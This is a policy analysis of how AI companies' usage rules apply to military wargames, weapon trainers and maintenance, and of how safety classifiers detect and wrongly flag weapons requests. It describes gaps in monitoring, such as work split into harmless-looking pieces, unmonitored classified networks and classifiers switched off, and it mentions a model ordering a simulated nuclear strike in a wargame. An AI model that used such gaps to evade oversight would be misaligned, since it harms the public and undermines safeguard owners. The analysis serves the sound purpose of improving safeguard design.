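The main objection is that armies use wargames to decide which weapons they want. Suppose an army plays a campaign with its 40-kilometre missile and loses because the launchers have to come within range of enemy guns. It plays again with an imaginary 60-kilometre version and wins. Officials can then cite that result in a requirement for a new missile.

AI makes this connection closer. With human players, an army might manage two or three games in a month, and the results would depend heavily on who was playing. With automated games, it could try ranges of 40, 50, 60 and 70 kilometres a hundred times each and see where extra range stops helping. If it won 35, 52, 55 and 56 games respectively, it would have a good argument for 50 kilometres. This is much like an engineer adjusting a design in a simulator, except that success means winning a battle instead of hitting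 a target.

Companies that build these tools want the results to have practical effects. Scale AI, for example, calls for experiments with "clear pathways into doctrine, training, and operational adoption". That aim is reasonable, but it makes it harder to argue that wargames are only games.

Militaries can also use wargames to rehearse real attacks. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes proposals to use AI wargaming platforms to evaluate plans during the formal process that American staffs follow before an operation. If the map, forces and targets are all real, the plan in the last simulation run may be the same as the attack order, except that nobody has signed it.

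This is a serious reason to restrict operational planning, but it concerns how an army uses the weapons it already has. Only the objection about requirements connects wargames to development, and it applies just to games that people run to choose or improve a weapon. Neither objection gives a company much reason to refuse to serve a class of cadets.

### "Test", "use" and "battlefield management"

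Anthropic's weapons section doesn't name wargames, and neither does OpenAI's line on weapons. Some of their words can still apply.

Anthropic's "test" covers simulations that measure what a weapon can do. In most wargames, the organisers set the weapon's performance. They tell the umpire that the missile hits eight times out of ten, and the players decide how to use it. An engineering simulation calculates that figure. A fairly practical rule is that a game isn't testing the missile if it assumes the missile's accuracy. Tools such as GenWar Sim can blur the distinction because they use physical models to work out what happens. Users who run one to find out whether the missile would hit are testing the missile, even if the software also scores a contest between two sides.

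A game that passes this test can still count as design. An army that tries four different missile ranges in a game assumes each one in turn, but it does so to choose a range for the real missile. Choosing that range is an early design decision, just as setting it in written requirements is.

OpenAI's word "use" most naturally applies to real operations. A model that helps a headquarters decide where to fire next week is helping it use weapons, even if the exercise is called a game. A cadet who fires a simulated missile at a simulated tank hasn't used a weapon, but an army college would probably still need OpenAI's approval, like other national security users.

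Anthropic's ban on "battlefield management" applies to tracking real people and their property, so it doesn't cover a game with invented forces. It could cover a planning tool that tracks real enemy units. Thunderforge may be one, since it includes Lattice, which combines data from drones and other sensors. The live data would be the problem, so the same tool might be acceptable in a classroom with the sensors disconnected.

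Anthropic's policy also forbids users to "facilitate or promote any act of violence" against people or property, and this rule is probably more relevant to attack planning than any of these words. Refining a plan for a real attack fits that description well, although the rule is mainly about extremism and doesn't mention armies. The ban on developing or operating targeting software also applies if the tool selects targets. Anthropic has already treated one such tool, the air-defence planning software from China, as a weapons case.

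Anthropic also forbids users to "plan the deployment" of nuclear weapons. Claude was not doing this in the ordinary sense when it decided to launch a tactical nuclear strike as the leader of an invented state in Payne's wargame, because the weapons existed only in the game. A literal reading of the rule might still cover that decision. If a military staff replaced the invented state with its own arsenal and a current list of targets, Claude would be planning a real deployment.

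### The missile trainer and the wargame

Suppose the manufacturer now asks a model to help build the operator trainer for the truck-launched missile. Much of the work, such as lesson plans, menus and scores, would be the same for a flight simulator or a driving school, but the trainer's purpose is to help a crew hit vehicles with a real missile. Anthropic's ban on software "for the testing or operation of weapons" arguably covers the trainer, though the wording fits software that runs the launcher better than software that teaches people to use it.

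The case is clearer if the trainer must behave exactly like the launcher. The easiest way to do this is to reproduce the launcher's aiming calculations, and code that reproduces them correctly could work on the launcher itself with few changes. That code is fire-control software, even if the first version only controls an image on a screen. A reviewer could therefore ask whether any part of the trainer would also work in the weapon.

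Training can also improve safety, since a crew that has practised what to do after a misfire is less likely to get hurt. A lesson limited to misfire procedures would be a good candidate for an exemption. But lessons in accurate shooting make the weapon more effective, as better maintenance does.

The table assumes ordinary accounts with no special terms.

| Request | Anthropic's public policy | OpenAI's public policy |
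|---|---|---|
| Write the trainer's lessons, menus and scoring | Doubtful: arguably software for operating a weapon | Uncertain: depends on whether "use" includes training |
| Reproduce the launcher's aiming calculations in the trainer | Prohibited as fire-control software | Very likely prohibited as development or use |
| Play the enemy commander in a wargame for cadets | Permitted, by omission | Permitted under the weapons line, but an army college probably needs approval |
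| Run automated wargames to choose the missile's range | Probably prohibited as design | Probably prohibited as development or procurement |
| Compare plans for firing real missiles at real targets | Prohibited as targeting, and probably as facilitating violence | Prohibited as use |

The wargame in the original list of nine tasks is a simulated campaign in which players place the launchers and decide when to fire. Like the cadets' game, it is permitted as long as its purpose is to teach. It would still be permitted if the cadets concluded that the missile needed a longer range and told the ministry. If the ministry then asked the model to replay the campaign at several ranges and recommend one, that request would be design work.

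## Can a company tell which stage a request belongs to?

A ministry choosing a missile's range and a cadet practising tactics may send a model nearly the same request. To apply a rule based on lifecycle stages, an AI company has to tell such requests apart using what it can see, which may be a few paragraphs of text or nothing at all.

### Why a request may not show its stage

The stage often depends on facts outside the conversation. The truck-launched missile's guidance code is the same the day before serial production begins and the day after. A user can tell the company which stage the missile has reached, but the company usually can't check whether that's true.

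One piece of work can also serve several stages. For example, a short program might calculate how far the missile flies at a given launch angle and wind speed and direction. Engineers use it to compare designs, and testers use it to work out why a shot fell short. The launcher uses it to aim, the operator trainer uses it to show a crew where its shot would have gone, and the wargame umpire uses it to decide whether a target was in range. Someone who asks a model to make this program faster could be working on any of these five uses.

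Engineers also routinely divide large jobs into small tasks, so a company may see only one piece at a time. Someone designing a missile may spend a morning finding out why a signal filter lags by 40 milliseconds, a problem that also comes up in heart monitors. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A company that judged each message separately would see mostly ordinary science and engineering.

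Coding agents partly solve this problem. An agent working in a project's folder reads file names, comments and test results that a person would not paste into a chat. But these reveal the work's purpose more clearly than its stage, since one folder may hold code for the prototype, the fielded missile and the trainer.

On some networks the company cannot see any requests, as with Anthropic's models at the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic pointed out in a court filing that the Pentagon can test the models before deployment. A test can show whether a model would write guidance code, but not whether anyone later asked it to. If a contract for such a network permitted weapons repair but forbade weapons design, Anthropic would have to trust the customer to obey it.

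Under its cloud arrangement with the Pentagon, OpenAI can also update its classifiers after deployment, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. But none of the red lines the classifiers check depends on which stage of its lifecycle a weapon is in.

Monitoring can also fail on a company's own platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging, which would have made it harder to find out later what those people had asked.

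### What the weapons classifiers detect

The best-documented weapons classifier is the nuclear one that Anthropic built with NNSA and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned that list into the classifier.

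To test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' chats, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly, which Anthropic rounded to 96% in its announcement.

Those percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so probably only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. The test therefore can't show whether the false alarm rate is zero or 1%, and that difference matters a great deal because almost all real conversations are harmless.

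Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. It caught prompts from the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running, but it also flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A further step that summarises several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic did not give an error rate for real traffic.

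The classifier separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and none of these figures measures whether it can recognise a stage. It could therefore flag a question about an ageing warhead part whether the person asking wanted to maintain the warhead or copy it. Failing to distinguish the two does little harm with nuclear weapons, because hardly anyone with an ordinary account has a legitimate reason to repair one.

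Requests about conventional weapons are harder to classify. Anthropic published no accuracy figures for the classifiers it announced in September 2026, which cover high-yield explosives and weapons development. It expects them to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use, and argues that starting with something and improving it is better than not addressing the risk. That is a good argument for blocking guidance code, but a weaker one for blocking the repair manual, because Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement whether "weapons development" includes maintenance, and a wrong classification would deny mechanics help with repairs.

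A company may also set a classifier to block more than it thinks is dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the company launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions from reaching the model and sent them to a less capable one. These included a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail and retrained it, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests.

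Anthropic could do the same for weapons by writing a rule that allows a model to clarify approved repair steps. Until it does, how much a maintenance contractor can get done may depend more on how wide the safety margin is than on the verbs in the usage policy.

### When most flags are wrong

Even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations concern weapon design, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 conversations correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

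The assumed 0.1% is realistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this kind, built mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. Its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. The newer system screens every exchange with a check that needs little compute and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, so a false alarm in the first check doesn't lead directly to a refusal.

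The table applies these rates to the invented million conversations. In the last row, 2,000 of the harmless conversations are about maintaining weapons or training crews to use them, and the classifier wrongly flags half of these.

| Wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% of harmless conversations | 95 | About 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% |
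| 0.05% | 95 | About 500 | 16% |
| 0.1%, but half of maintenance and training conversations | 95 | About 2,000 | 4.5% |

Maintenance and training texts are likely to cause such errors because they share much of their vocabulary with design documents. A designer specifies how the warhead arms itself, a technician checks that it has done so, and an instructor teaches the crew what to do if it hasn't. All three write about the same arming switch, often with the same diagram. In the last row, a technician has a 50% chance of being flagged in each conversation, although the classifier's overall false alarm rate is only 0.2%.

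A test from computer security also suggests that mistakes are more common near the line between permitted and forbidden requests. Anthropic (2026) gave its Claude Haiku 5.5 model 61 forbidden requests, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, ten times each. The model refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. It failed to help with 1.1% of the permitted requests, about 22 times the 0.05% refusal rate for harmless traffic. The comparison is rough because this test measured the model's own refusals, not a classifier's flags. A similar test comparing requests for guidance code with requests for repair manuals would give much better evidence about stages than any figure published so far.

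The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does after a flag. If it closed every flagged account, it would shut out about ten harmless users for each weapon designer. If an employee instead spent five minutes reviewing each flag, the 1,095 flags would take about 91 hours. That is manageable for a million conversations, but a popular service handles far more.

### Drawing the line somewhere else

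A company that can't reliably see the stage could base its rule on something else.

One option is to judge a request by the function of the work, meaning whether it involves aiming, firing or guidance. Anthropic has a comparable rule in computer security. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, users at all access levels can look for flaws in source code, the form that programmers write, but Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers search those more often. A reviewer can apply this kind of rule without knowing how far the user's project has progressed.

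A function rule settles most cases involving software updates and excludes the truck's brakes and the cadets' wargame. But people would then argue about what counts as part of a function. Neither a motor that adds 20 kilometres of range nor a bigger warhead aims, fires or guides anything. The company could add "delivering force" to the list of functions, which the phrase "weapons functionalities" arguably includes already, but the rule would then cover nearly every part of a missile, including parts that only need repair.

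The company could look at the user instead. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows how this might work. Security professionals apply for one of three levels of access by describing their work, confirming their identity and attesting to their security controls. Those approved must still follow the usage policy, and most must let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

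Anthropic's reasons for favouring such programmes in biology also apply to weapons. In its September threat report, the company concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields, so a classifier can't prevent all the harm without also blocking some beneficial uses. Checking users would help most with maintenance and training, because instructions that are routine in an army workshop are worrying in the hands of an armed group that has captured the missile.

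The new dispute would be about which armies and contractors to trust. Anthropic is more cautious about giving advanced security tools to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, but nearly all applicants to a weapons maintenance programme would be organisations of this kind. A user's identity is also a poor guide to what they are working on. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. And a contractor approved for repairs might ask for help with a new warhead, so the company would still have to define what the approval covers.

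A rule based on effect would depend on how much the model's help adds to someone's military capability. It would distinguish repairs from upgrades, and copying a required range into a template from working out what the range should be. But, as with the B61-12, people could disagree about the right baseline. The same guidance code might save an established manufacturer a week and give a small armed group a weapon it could not have built on its own.

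Effects are also hard to judge quickly. In one biological case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. After examining the exchanges in detail, Anthropic estimated that the model had given only limited help. Investigators can do this afterward, but a classifier has to decide before the user gets an answer.

Finally, the company could have people review difficult cases. A reviewer can ask why a part needs replacing, read the specification and impose conditions. This would suit safety tests, substitutes for obsolete parts, and the replacement propellant that would increase the missile's range from 40 kilometres to 43. But a wait of seven business days is more tolerable for designing a new motor than for fixing a launcher that accepts firing commands from any laptop. The reviewer also may not be allowed to read a classified manual.

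Case review would also make the company something like a licensing office for weapons work. The Pentagon has already objected to a supplier having a say in its operations, and contractors would want a way to appeal. The company could reduce these complaints by publishing the reasons for its decisions, as Norway's ethics council does, although much of the detail would be secret.

### Seven requests under three rules

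The table applies three of these rules to the truck-launched missile. In the user rule column, the customer is a lawful contractor whom the AI company has approved only for maintenance and training. Case review has no column because its results depend on the reviewer.

| Request | By function | By user | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule the assembly line | Permitted | Outside the approval | Doubtful: the army may get more missiles sooner |
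| Explain how to replace the battery | Permitted | Permitted | Probably permitted: it restores the old range |
| Explain how to realign the camera | Prohibited | Permitted | Probably permitted: it restores the old accuracy |
| Design a motor for 60 kilometres | Permitted, unless "delivering force" counts | Outside the approval | Prohibited |
| Make the launcher reject unknown computers | Prohibited | Permitted, if maintenance includes patches | Permitted |
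| Write lessons in accurate shooting | Permitted | Permitted | Doubtful: crews will hit more targets |
| Run wargames to choose the missile's range | Permitted | Outside the approval | Probably prohibited |

The entries in the user column are clear only because the approval is limited to maintenance and training. Those are lifecycle stages, so the company still has to work out which stage each request belongs to. But it now knows who is asking and can hold the contractor to a signed description of the work.

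The function rule produces the least sensible results for the motor and the launcher's security, but it is the easiest to automate. A company could use it as a first filter and exempt approved contractors making repairs such as realigning the camera. It would also need a second check for changes in range or destructive power, and a person would review any request that either check flags. The motor request would then go to a reviewer, and the contractor could fix the launcher without waiting a week.
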